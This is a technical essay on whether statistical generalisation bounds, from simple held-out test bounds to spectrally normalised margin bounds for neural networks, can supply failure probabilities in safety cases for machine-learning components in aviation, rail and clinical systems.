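# Generalisation Guarantees as Evidence in Safety Cases for Machine Learning Systems

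## What a safety case claims and what a generalisation bound says

A machine learning model learns from examples. Engineers might collect fifty thousand labelled chest X-rays and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match most of the labels. The trained model then labels new X-rays. Generalisation is the model's ability to get new cases right. A generalisation guarantee, or generalisation bound, is a mathematical upper limit on how often the model will get them wrong, which holds with a stated confidence if certain assumptions about the data are true.

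A safety case is the argument that the builders of a hazardous system give for putting it into use. Aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers have long written them. Cars and clinical software now contain learned models, and a safety case for such a product needs a defensible figure for how often the model errs. A generalisation bound, which comes from statistics, appears to provide one, but it takes care to work out what the bound can support because statisticians and safety engineers use words such as "confidence" and "failure" in different senses.

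### Claims, arguments and evidence

The UK Ministry of Defence's standard 00-056 defines a safety case as a structured argument and a body of evidence that together make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for one stated use in one stated setting. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure in the ministry's safety manual, quotes this definition. The case covers only that use and setting, so a safety case for a braking system on dry motorways does not show that the same system is safe in snow.

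*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as test results or design reviews, establishes facts. An argument is the rule that connects evidence to claims, often by splitting a large claim into smaller ones about components and operating conditions.

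*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a system that warns a distracted crew of no-entry signs while their aircraft taxis, using a forward-facing camera and a neural network that searches the images for the signs. The top claim of a safety case for this system might be that the crew gets a warning when the aircraft approaches a no-entry sign, except with a tolerably small probability. The argument would be that a warning can be missed only if the cockpit display, the controller or the sign detector fails, and that the combined probability of these failures stays within the tolerable limit. The evidence would include reliability data for the hardware, reviews of the conventional software and test results for the detector.

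Under ASEMS, a project must provide evidence that each component meets its requirement. It must also show that meeting the component requirements is enough to satisfy the system requirement they derive from. A generalisation bound can help only with the first of these.

### From a tolerable hazard rate to a limit on errors

Safety engineers often state the top claim as a frequency. The tolerable hazard rate is the highest acceptable rate of dangerous failure for a function. Railway standards sort functions into four safety integrity levels by this rate. It is between one hazard per million hours and one per 100,000 hours at level 1, and between one per billion hours and one per 100 million hours at level 4. On the Copenhagen Metro, speed control is level 4 and door management is level 3, according to Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*.

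These authors, who work for the train maker Alstom, compare the rates with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for and conclude that the models fall short. The comparison is loose, because accuracy is a share of decisions, a hazard rate is a number of events per hour, and many wrong decisions never lead to a hazard. But a model that decides several times a second has many chances an hour to go wrong, so converting errors per decision to errors per hour tends to widen the gap. Only the design of the system around the model could narrow it.

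In Pai's example, aviation guidance allows a failure with minor effects, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, about once in 1,000 flight hours. This allowance is divided among the components using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that produce the hazard. The sign detector's share is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight meets two no-entry signs, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

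The network does not have to recognise the sign in every image. It examines twelve images during the approach, and the system confirms a sign if at least six contain a detection, so a sign goes unreported only when the network misses it seven times or more. If each image is an independent trial with miss probability p, the chance of this is a sum of binomial terms:

P(at least 7 misses in 12) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12.

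The sum equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. By this calculation, a network that misses the sign in about one image out of eight is good enough for a system that is allowed to miss one sign in 5,000.

The calculation holds only on paper because successive video frames are far from independent, as Pai concedes. If glare hides the sign and the network gives the same wrong answer twelve times in a row, voting does not correct the error. In the extreme case where all twelve answers always agree, the 12.4% miss rate per image is also the miss rate per sign, some 600 times the allowance. Pai replies that the binomial model serves only to set the requirement, and that engineers must verify the finished system on realistic, correlated image sequences. That is reasonable, but it makes the per-sign test the one that the safety case needs, because a detector could meet the per-image figure and still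 fail the per-sign figure.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, take the same approach from the top down for robots and underwater vehicles. They search systematically for hazards, build a fault tree, and derive a limit on what they call the probability of misclassification per random input. The random input is drawn according to the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. The same classifier can be reliable for one operator and unreliable for another with a different mix of inputs, so a failure probability has no definite meaning unless the profile is specified.

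### The held-out bound

Suppose that inputs and their correct answers come from one fixed probability distribution. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) defines the true error of a classifier as the probability that it errs on a fresh example from that distribution. Nobody knows the distribution, so a tester cannot observe the true error, but can measure the empirical error, which is the fraction of mistakes on a particular set of examples. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the error on the training data. For example, a model that has merely memorised its training data may make no mistakes on it but err on a third of fresh examples, a gap of about 33 percentage points.

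Pai proves that a yes-or-no classifier's true error equals its failure probability when every wrong answer counts as a failure. A result from learning theory can therefore supply a failure probability in a fault tree.

The simplest bound needs one model, which the developers have fixed before anyone consults the test data, and n independent test cases. Write R for the true error and R̂ for the fraction of test cases that the model gets wrong. Each test case behaves like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability R, and R̂ is the average of n tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance that such an average falls far below its expected value:

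P(R − R̂ > ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Call the right-hand side δ and solve for ε. This gives ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), and so, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the test cases,

R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 10,000 test cases, 100 mistakes and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is about 0.0122, and the true error is at most about 2.2%. The formula does not depend on the model's size, so a network with a billion parameters and a three-line rule get the same bound from the same test result. Halving the square-root term takes four times as many test cases.

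Hoeffding's inequality is loose when errors are rare, because it allows for as much variation as a fair coin has, and a coin that almost always lands the same way varies much less. Langford recommends computing the binomial probabilities exactly, which lowers the limit in the example above from 2.2% to about 1.2%.

The saving is largest when the model makes no mistakes at all in the test. A model with true error ε passes n independent cases without a mistake with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). Setting exp(−εn) equal to δ gives

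R ≤ ln(1/δ) / n.

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.0003, or three errors in 10,000. It now shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n.

Even with this favourable formula, strict targets require many trials. A tester would need about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a miss to support Pai's figure of one missed sign in 5,000 at δ = 0.05. Supporting the laxest rate at railway level 4 directly, with each hour treated as one trial, would take about 300 million hours without a hazard. Pai's own sample-size calculation concerns single images. The network may miss at most 12.4% of them, the design target is 10%, and Pai takes half the difference, 0.012, as the tolerance for statistical error. With δ = 0.001 and a two-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, the calculation gives 26,393 independent images.

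### Why training data give a weaker bound

The training error cannot replace the test error in this formula, because the derivation assumes that the model was fixed before the data were seen. Sutherland (2025) explains the problem in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, lecture notes from the University of British Columbia. The training algorithm chose the model by looking at all the training examples, so the model's mistakes on those examples are no longer independent of one another, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply.

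When many candidates are tested, the best record can be due to chance. If 1,000 people each guess the outcome of ten coin tosses, it is more likely than not that at least one of them will get all ten right. That person has a perfect record but a true error rate of 50%. A training algorithm searches through far more than 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the best record on the training data.

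The standard remedy, uniform convergence, is to demand a bound that holds for every candidate at once, so that it also holds for whichever one the algorithm picks. For a finite collection of M models the union bound is enough: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Each model has at most an exp(−2nε²) chance of looking better than it is by more than ε, so the chance that any of them does is at most M exp(−2nε²). Solving as before gives

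R ≤ R̂ + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The term ln M in the bound accounts for choosing among M models, and it is small when M is modest. A team that compares 1,000 versions of its model on the same 10,000 test cases and keeps the best one must raise its allowance from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points. The team should therefore count the versions accurately, but it need not avoid comparing them.

For neural networks, this method requires an impractical number of examples. Sutherland considers a 100-megabyte network, which is small by current standards. Its 800 million bits can take 2 to the power of 800 million values, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 555 million. The method then needs about 28 billion examples to guarantee, with a probability of only 50%, that training finds a network within 20 percentage points of the best one of that size.

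Much of that penalty is unnecessary, because the union bound counts two networks separately even if they differ only in the fifth decimal place of one parameter and give the same answers almost everywhere. Two classical measures depend on how the models behave instead. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of models is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split some sets of three points in all eight ways but cannot split any set of four in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the best model in the family can match random labels on the inputs actually in hand, averaged over many random labellings. If a family can match random labels, its match with the real labels is weak evidence of learning.

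Condurache, in *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning*, written at the car-parts maker Bosch and the University of Lübeck, gives a bound in terms of the VC dimension d, for a model that makes k mistakes on n training examples:

R ≤ 2k/n + (4/n) (d log(2en/d) + log(4/δ)).

With 10,000 examples, no training mistakes and a VC dimension of 1,000, the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the bound does not rule out any error rate. Such a bound is vacuous and does not belong in a safety case, even if the theorem behind it is correct. Margin bounds, which account for how clearly a classifier scores the correct class above the others, are one attempt to get tighter bounds for large models.

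Researchers still use training-set bounds partly because every example set aside for testing is one fewer to learn from, and Langford notes that this loss is severe for some problems. In a safety case, however, the held-out bound ought to be the default whenever the developer can obtain a fresh test set, because it is simpler and usually much tighter.

### What every such bound leaves open

The confidence parameter δ refers to the draw of the test data. If δ is 0.05 and many teams tested many models in this way, at most about one team in twenty would draw a test set so lucky that the team's computed limit fell below the true error. This does not mean that the model has a 95% chance of being right about the next patient, or that 95% of patients are safe. Pai avoids the word "confidence" for δ because the word already has another meaning in aircraft certification.

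If one team in twenty gets a wrong bound, many safety cases will be wrong. Choosing a much smaller δ loosens the bound relatively little, because the bound depends on δ through a logarithm. Moving from δ = 0.05 to one in a million makes the zero-error limit only 4.6 times larger, or requires 4.6 times as many test cases to keep the limit the same. The value 0.05 is a convention from scientific publishing, and there is no particular reason to use it in a safety case.

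The bound also applies to the average error rate over all inputs. In the example with 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases, all the mistakes might be on the 100 images taken at night. The model would then be useless after dark, but its bound would still be 2.2%. A trained network that no longer learns always gives the same answer for the same input, as Pai stresses, so the only randomness is in which inputs arrive. A claim about night driving needs its own bound, and only night images count towards its n. A hundred night images without a mistake would only support an upper limit of 3% on the error rate at night.

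Robustness guarantees have a different form from generalisation bounds, and neither can replace the other. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe certificates that each establish, for a single input, that no disturbance below a certain size will change the model's answer. Such a certificate covers the worst case near that input, but the answer it protects may be wrong.

The formulas so far count a missed tumour and a false alarm equally, as one mistake each. Engineers can weight them differently, and Hoeffding's inequality still applies, but the allowance grows with the largest weight. If a missed tumour counts as 100 and a false alarm as 1, the allowance for 10,000 cases rises from 0.0122 to 1.22, which would far exceed an observed weighted average of 0.01. Bounding the two error rates separately is often better. The limit on misses then depends on the number of patients who have a tumour,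 and 10,000 scans may include only a hundred of them. Pai's analysis covers only scenes that contain a sign and leaves false alarms for later work. Pai acknowledges that this makes the present requirements too optimistic.

The last assumption is that all examples, past and future, are independent draws from one fixed distribution (the i.i.d. assumption). Langford calls it the only unverifiable assumption in the theory and says that the strength of every result depends on it. It can fail in two ways. The examples may depend on one another. A camera that records thirty frames a second could collect as many images as Pai's 26,393 in under fifteen minutes, but they might show only a handful of signs. Or the distribution may differ between the test and the field, because the hospital has bought a new scanner or because the test drives took place in summer. No calculation on the test data can rule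 this out. Condurache traces several of safety engineers' usual worries about learned models to the quality of the sample or to the i.i.d. assumption itself. These include distribution shift, rare events missing from the sample, and test data that overlap with the training data.

A safety case therefore has to treat the assumption as a separate claim with its own evidence. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) adopts a method of arguing separately for confidence in the evidence, in the context and in the inference that connects them. For a generalisation bound, the mathematics and the test records belong under evidence, the match between the test distribution and the conditions of use belongs under context, and the step from a classification error to a hazard belongs under inference. The paper also ranks kinds of uncertainty. A confidence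 interval measures uncertainty near the bottom of the scale, where the structure that generates the outcomes is known. Higher levels cover doubts about whether the evidence is complete and, above those, doubts about whether anyone understands that structure at all. Adding test cases from the same source narrows the interval but does not reduce these higher-level doubts.

### Kaindl and Kramer's proposal

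*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes using generalisation bounds directly in hazard analysis. Engineers have long used failure probabilities for hardware, but the standards for conventional software require a rigorous development process and not a failure probability. Kaindl and Kramer argue that learning theory can supply this probability for a learned classifier, and that the resulting safety case might even be better than those for ordinary software.

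In their procedure, developers prepare data and train a classifier as usual, then estimate its error probability in controlled experiments and compute a generalisation bound. If the bound is too high for the purpose, they add data, above all "edge cases" and "near misses", and repeat the process until the bound is low enough.

The analyst then uses the result in the safety analysis of the whole system. An error is a wrong answer, whereas a failure is the component's inability to perform its function at all. A fault in the computer that runs the model can also cause a failure, so the analyst combines the measured error and the bound with the hardware's failure probability. Next, the analyst works out how a failure of the component would lead to a hazard, derives a limit on the hazard's probability, and compares that limit with the tolerable hazard rate. Kaindl and Kramer prefer the bound to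 the raw error rate because it is more cautious. They also expect the figure to depend on the operating situation, much as an electronic part's failure rate depends on temperature.

They concede that the middle of the loop raises a difficulty, because the bound is valid only if the training examples are drawn at random from the distribution the system will meet, and hand-picked edge cases are not. A developer who adds 5,000 images of pedestrians in dark clothing at dusk will probably get a better detector, but the enlarged training set over-represents dusk, so the theorem no longer covers it. They say that preserving the assumption will take some care, and describe their procedure as a "heuristic use" of statistical learning theory that is still more reliable than empirical errors alone. Condurache's advice to keep collecting examples on which the model performs poorly leads to the same problem.

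How much this matters depends on the bound. Kaindl and Kramer had training-set bounds in mind. They knew that VC and Rademacher bounds fail for deep networks and hoped that newer ones would work better, though they acknowledged that the values of these newer bounds were still orders of magnitude from the measured error. A held-out bound avoids this problem because it places no condition on the training data. Developers can train on any edge cases they like, as long as they test on a fresh random sample from the field. If they also want edge cases in the test, they can compute a separate bound for each group and weight the groups by their frequency in use, but they then need evidence about those frequencies.

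The loop's second weakness is that a team that repeats the test after every round and stops at the first satisfactory result has several chances to get one by luck. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the bounds was wrong could be as high as 50% after ten rounds at δ = 0.05. A simple fix is to give each round a tenth of the total δ and use a new test set each time, so that no model is tested on data that influenced it.

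For changing conditions, Kaindl and Kramer suggest adding a layer that recognises the context, such as a Californian highway or an old Italian city, and selects the matching distribution or model. The classifier would abstain outside the range where its error rates are under control. This would make the i.i.d. assumption more plausible within each context. However, the added layer could misidentify the context, so the hazard analysis would also need an error probability for that layer.

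## Margin bounds computed on image classifiers

Margin bounds are among the newer training-set bounds that Kaindl and Kramer hoped would work for deep networks. The margin is the score a classifier gives the correct class minus the highest score it gives any other class. Researchers have computed these bounds on real image classifiers, but so far the results are of little use in a safety case.

### Networks that fit random labels

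Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, reported an experiment that shaped this research. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. This removed any relationship between images and labels, so no model could be expected to classify more than about 10% of new images correctly. They then trained several standard networks on the random labels, using the same settings as for the true labels. An Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on test images. With the true labels and no regularisation (measures that discourage overfitting), the same network also reached 100% on its training data, but 85.75% on test images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network learned 95.20%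 of about a million random labels spread over 1,000 categories.

The two CIFAR-10 runs used the same architecture, training algorithm and number of examples, but the generalisation gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random labels. A bound that depends only on those three things and holds for any data distribution has to cover both runs, so it must allow a gap of 90 points even for the network trained on true labels. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity fail most directly, because Rademacher complexity measures how well networks can fit random labels, and these networks fit them almost perfectly.

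The experiment is also evidence against the reply that training confines a network to a small family of simple functions, however many parameters it has. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the effective family were small, the training error on the random labels would have been high. Regularisation does not account for the difference either. Random cropping and a penalty on large weights raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so the network generalised fairly well without them.

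The experiment does not undermine the held-out bound, because a tester with a hundred fresh images would have seen that the random-label network was useless. A bound computed from training data, however, must depend on some quantity that differs between the two trained networks.

### Why a wide margin should help

If a straight line separates two groups of points with a wide gap between them, the line can shift or tilt a little without changing any point's label. A rough description of the line is then enough, whereas a very narrow gap would require many decimal places. When the gap is wide, thousands of nearly identical lines can therefore count as one candidate in the union bound.

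*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the benefit of margin bounds with the support vector machine, an older method that picks the plane separating the classes with the widest gap. The VC bound for such planes grows with the number of measurements in each input, and becomes useless once that number approaches the number of examples. A margin bound depends on the distance from the plane to the nearest data point, relative to the spread of the data, and not on the number of measurements.

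In a neural network, the margin is a difference between scores, and the scale of the scores is arbitrary. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any answers. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound using the raw margin would be invalid because anyone could shrink the bound by rescaling the weights. The margin has to be divided by some measure of how strongly the network amplifies its inputs.

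### The spectrally normalised bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, measure this amplification with spectral norms. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Take a network of L layers with weight matrices A₁ to A_L, and n independent training examples from one distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error R of every such network satisfies, for every margin threshold γ > 0,

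R ≤ R̂_γ + Õ( ‖X‖₂ · C · ln(W) / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ) / n) ),

where the spectral complexity C is

C = ( ∏ᵢ ρᵢ ‖Aᵢ‖_σ ) · ( Σᵢ ‖Aᵢᵀ − Mᵢᵀ‖₂,₁^(2/3) / ‖Aᵢ‖_σ^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The symbols have the following meanings.

- R̂_γ is at most the fraction of training examples with a margin of γ or less. It penalises correct answers with a narrow margin as well as wrong ones.
- ‖X‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all the training inputs. If every input has length 1, it equals √n, and the complexity term becomes C · ln(W) / (γ√n).
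- W is the largest width anywhere in the network, and it enters only through its logarithm.
- ρᵢ limits how much the fixed function after layer i can stretch differences. For the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it is 1.
- ‖Aᵢ‖_σ is the spectral norm of layer i. The product over all layers limits how far the scores can move when the input moves by one unit. Such a limit is a Lipschitz constant.
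- Mᵢ is a reference matrix that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. It is often zero, and for networks whose layers start close to the identity map it can be the identity.
- ‖·‖₂,₁ is the (2,1)-norm. For the transposed matrix in the formula, it is the sum, over the neurons in the layer, of the length of each neuron's vector of incoming weights.
- Õ hides constants and further logarithms.

Raising the margin threshold γ shrinks the complexity term but makes more training examples count as errors. The theorem holds for all thresholds at once, so the analyst may choose the best one after training. Apart from smaller terms, the gap depends on the ratio of complexity to margin. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) notes that a tight bound needs both low complexity and a high margin.

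Anyone who computes the bound should copy the formula from the original paper, because the second factor of C is easy to get wrong. Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, writes each ratio in that factor as a matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by that same norm, so every ratio equals 1 whatever the weights are. The 2017 preprint uses the sum of the absolute values of the entries where the final version uses the (2,1)-norm, which is never larger and can be much smaller.

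### How the proof works

The proof first replaces the count of mistakes with a smoother loss, the ramp loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a margin of at least γ, and falls in a straight line between the two. The true error never exceeds the average ramp loss. Changing each score by at most ε changes the margin by at most 2ε and the ramp loss by at most 2ε/γ. Two networks whose scores differ by much less than γ therefore have nearly the same loss, so the proof can use one representative for both.

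The next step is to count the representatives, which together form a cover. For a single layer, let a be a limit on the (2,1)-norm of the weights and b the overall size of the data entering the layer. The logarithm of the number of representatives needed to approximate the layer's output within ε is at most about a²b²/ε², times a logarithm of the matrix's dimensions. This count comes from approximating the matrix by an average of a few simple pieces. The number of pieces depends on the norm and barely on the number of weights, so the bound does not grow in proportion to the parameter count.

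The proof then bounds the approximation error one layer at a time. The error after layer i is at most ρᵢ‖Aᵢ‖_σ times the error before it, plus the new error from approximating layer i itself. An error in the first layer can therefore be multiplied by the spectral norm of every later layer, which gives the product in the bound. The numbers of representatives for the layers multiply, so their logarithms add, which gives the sum. The exponents 2/3 and 3/2 come from dividing the permitted error among the layers in the way that keeps the cover as small as possible. A standard integral converts the size of the cover into a Rademacher complexity, which gives a bound on the true error.

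The product of spectral norms is pessimistic because it assumes that the direction layer 1 stretches most is also the one layer 2 stretches most, and so on through the network. Yet a proof of this type cannot drop the product. Bartlett and colleagues show that the Rademacher complexity of the family of all networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most r grows in proportion to r. Any improvement has to use more information about the particular network.

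### A worked example

Suppose a network has five ReLU layers, each with a spectral norm of 2 and a (2,1)-norm of 20, and the reference matrices are zero. The product of the spectral norms is 2⁵ = 32. Each ratio in the second factor is 20/2 = 10, so that factor is (5 × 10^(2/3))^(3/2) = 5^(3/2) × 10, or about 112. The complexity C is therefore about 3,580.

With inputs of length 1, a margin threshold of 1 and 50,000 examples, the complexity term without its constants and logarithms is 3,580 / √50,000, or about 16. The bound therefore allows an error rate of up to 1,600%, which makes it vacuous, and the omitted factors would make it larger. Because the term shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1.3 billion examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a held-out test needs 150 fresh cases for the same allowance of 0.1 at δ = 0.05.

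Rescaling the weights does not change the term. Halving every layer's weights reduces the product from 32 to 1, but it also divides all the scores by 32, so the margin falls from 1 to 1/32 and the term is still 16. Errors in the formula can change it greatly. Khazem's misprint would give a term of 1.6, and leaving out the second factor would give 0.14, a false result that looks usable.

The ratio of 10 is generous. In a square layer of 512 neurons with random Gaussian weights, the (2,1)-norm is roughly 256 times the spectral norm. Five such layers would raise the term from 16 to about 400. Measuring the weights from their initial values instead of from zero reduces the term if training moves them only a little.

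Bartlett and colleagues used their bound to compare networks and did not present it as a numerical certificate. They trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The raw margins looked much the same, but after division by the spectral complexity the random-label margins were clearly smaller. The bound therefore contains a quantity that distinguishes Zhang and colleagues' two networks. The normalised margins also ranked the datasets sensibly. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that almost any method can classify, had far larger margins than CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. During training, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, and dividing by the margin removed this growth.

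### Bounds that grow with more data

Even a bound that is far too large should fall as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this on MNIST. They trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 neurons on training sets of different sizes. They updated the weights after each example and stopped once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. This rule fixed γ at 10 for every network, which made the bounds comparable.

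The test error fell roughly as m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples, while the 2017 bound and a close relative grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error fell to about 37% of its former value and the bounds became nearly five times as large. Both bounds have √m in the denominator, but the product of spectral norms in the numerator grew about in proportion to m. The bounds still grew with m at larger values of γ. A developer who relied on such a bound and collected more data, as Kaindl and Kramer's procedure recommends, could therefore find that the bound got worse even though the classifier had improved.

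Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the underlying method, uniform convergence, was at fault, and built an example in which it provably fails. Each input has a short part that carries the signal and a much longer part of pure noise. Training multiplies each example by its label, +1 or −1, and uses the sum as the weights of a linear classifier. The signal then adds 4 to the score for the correct label on any input. The noise adds about 32 more on a training input, because the weights contain a copy of that input's own noise. It adds almost nothing on a new input, so the classifier is still nearly always right.

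Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives an ordinary dataset, as probable as the original, but the classifier gets every example wrong because the score for the right answer is about 4 − 32 = −28. Uniform convergence requires the measured error and the true error to be close for every classifier that training might produce, on all but a fraction δ of datasets. Each classifier has its own reversed dataset, and excluding a fraction δ of datasets cannot remove them all. The bound must therefore be close to 100%, although the true error is close to zero. This holds even if the family contains only classifiers that training produces and that all have a low test error.

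Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a trained network. The data lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and the network was trained to classify each point by its sphere. Its test error fell steadily as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point.

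This result is narrower than the title may suggest, as the paper makes clear. The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches. The proof does not cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. It concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far the measured error can lie from the true error in either direction, whereas a safety case needs only one direction. However, purely one-sided versions are hard to construct, and the paper argues that PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern randomised models, have the same limitation in these examples. Dziugaite and colleagues later found that most measures they tested correctly predict the effect of a larger training set, though some measures based on Frobenius norms grew with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.

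The held-out bound is again unaffected, because the chance of drawing a reversed copy of the training set as the test set is negligible.

### Which measures track the generalisation gap

Even a vacuous bound might help a developer choose between models if networks with lower bounds generalised better. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. For the main analysis, they picked three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, batch size and learning rate, and trained a network with each of the 2,187 possible combinations on CIFAR-10 to about the same training loss. They then checked whether each measure ranked the networks in the same order as the generalisation gap.

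They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of networks, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they are unrelated. The rankings agree on a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs.

| Measure | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound, similar to the 2017 one | −0.537 | 23% |
| Distance of the weights from their initial values | −0.263 | 37% |
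| Inverse of the output margin | 0.124 | 56% |
| Path norm (based on products of weights along each route through the network) | 0.373 | 69% |
| Sharpness, with changes scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 74% |

The spectral bound predicted generalisation much worse than guessing. For each of the seven settings, it tended to predict the wrong direction of change, most strongly for depth. Sharpness, which did best, reflects how little the weights must change before training error rises noticeably.

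This seems to contradict Bartlett and colleagues, whose measure tracked the gap well. However, they compared networks of one architecture, and the largest contrast in their data came from randomising the labels. Jiang and colleagues warn against this kind of test because random labels change the problem artificially, and a measure may separate true from random labels without ranking realistic networks correctly. The same caution applies to Hur (2026), who reports in *When Quantum Meets AI* that margins track the gap better than parameter counts do in small quantum neural networks. Those experiments also randomised labels, along with varying the depth and design of the circuit.

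Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because a measure with a good average may still fail badly for some particular change. They hold that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its weakest prediction. They tested 24 measures in 1.6 million comparisons on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In each comparison, the measure had to predict which of two networks, differing in one setting, had the larger generalisation gap. They discarded comparisons in which the difference between the gaps could not be distinguished from noise, which left only 328 of 4,000 cases for width. Every measure had at least one case in which it predicted the wrong direction in every repetition.

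That standard is severe, because one bad case among many is enough for a measure to fail. Some measures were reliable in a large share of cases, and norm-based ones did comparatively well when only the learning rate changed. For a developer looking for a hint about which network to try next, the average may be the better guide. A safety argument that rests on the ranking would need the stricter standard, because nobody knows in advance whether a given network is one of the bad cases. A fault tree also requires a failure probability, which even a perfect ranking would not provide.

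Both groups wanted to explain why networks generalise. Dziugaite and colleagues note that a held-out test estimates the error precisely but gives a theorist almost no insight into why the network generalises. A safety case needs the error estimate but can do without the explanation.

### Attempts to tighten the bounds in 2025 and 2026

The general opinion of these bounds has changed little. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes norm-based bounds as vacuous for networks with more parameters than training examples, and repeats the finding that the bounds can fall when the true generalisation gap rises. Recent work tries to replace the product of norms with a quantity that better reflects the structure of trained networks.

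The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts, and training tends to make it low. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) uses this to derive a bound that can depend on norms, parameter count or a mix of the two at each layer. When it depends only on parameter count, the spectral norms have no influence, and the number of examples needed grows as width × rank × depth squared. For five layers of width 512 and rank 10, this product is 128,000. With 50,000 examples, the corresponding term in the bound is about 1.6, again without constants and logarithms. This is a tenth of the figure in the worked example, but the bound is still vacuous.

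Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, look at the data inside the network instead of the weights. As images pass through the layers, their internal representations often occupy only a few directions. Li and Xu call the smoothed count of these directions the effective dimension, and show that, up to constants and logarithms and with some simplification,

gap ≲ √( (1/n) Σ (width of layer + width of previous layer) × effective dimension of the layer's input ).

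For five layers of width 512 and 50,000 examples, the bound is about 1.0 with an effective dimension of 10 and about 0.32 with an effective dimension of 1. In the experiments, larger networks often had lower effective dimensions, so the bound improved with network size, as actual performance does. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the effective rank of most layers fell to nearly zero.

A safety case could not cite this result yet. Li and Xu prove one version without extra conditions, but it depends partly on the true data distribution, which nobody knows. An engineer could compute the other version from the training data alone, but it holds only if the relevant directions can be estimated accurately enough from that data. Li and Xu describe checking this condition as a substantive open problem and suggest that splitting the sample might avoid it. But an engineer who can set data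 aside for this can also use it to compute a held-out bound, which needs no such condition.

*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) extends the approach to transformers, the architecture behind language models and many recent image models. The analyst can choose the spectral quantities after training to suit the network. Other researchers have obtained non-vacuous bounds by compressing the network or adding randomness to its weights, though the guarantee then covers the altered network rather than the original.

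If a margin bound became tight enough, it would support the same claim about average error as a held-out bound, such as Pai's limit of 12.4% on missed signs per image. Hand-picked training examples would invalidate the margin bound, as in Kaindl and Kramer's procedure.

### Output margin and distance in input space

Margins can also support robustness certificates of the kind Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe, which concern one input at a time. Rescaling a network's last layer changes the margin but not the distance an input must travel before its label flips, so Bartlett and colleagues are wrong, taken literally, to equate the two. Their evidence shows a weaker link. When they added random noise to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins, 5.86% of the labels flipped, against 0.04% for images with high margins.

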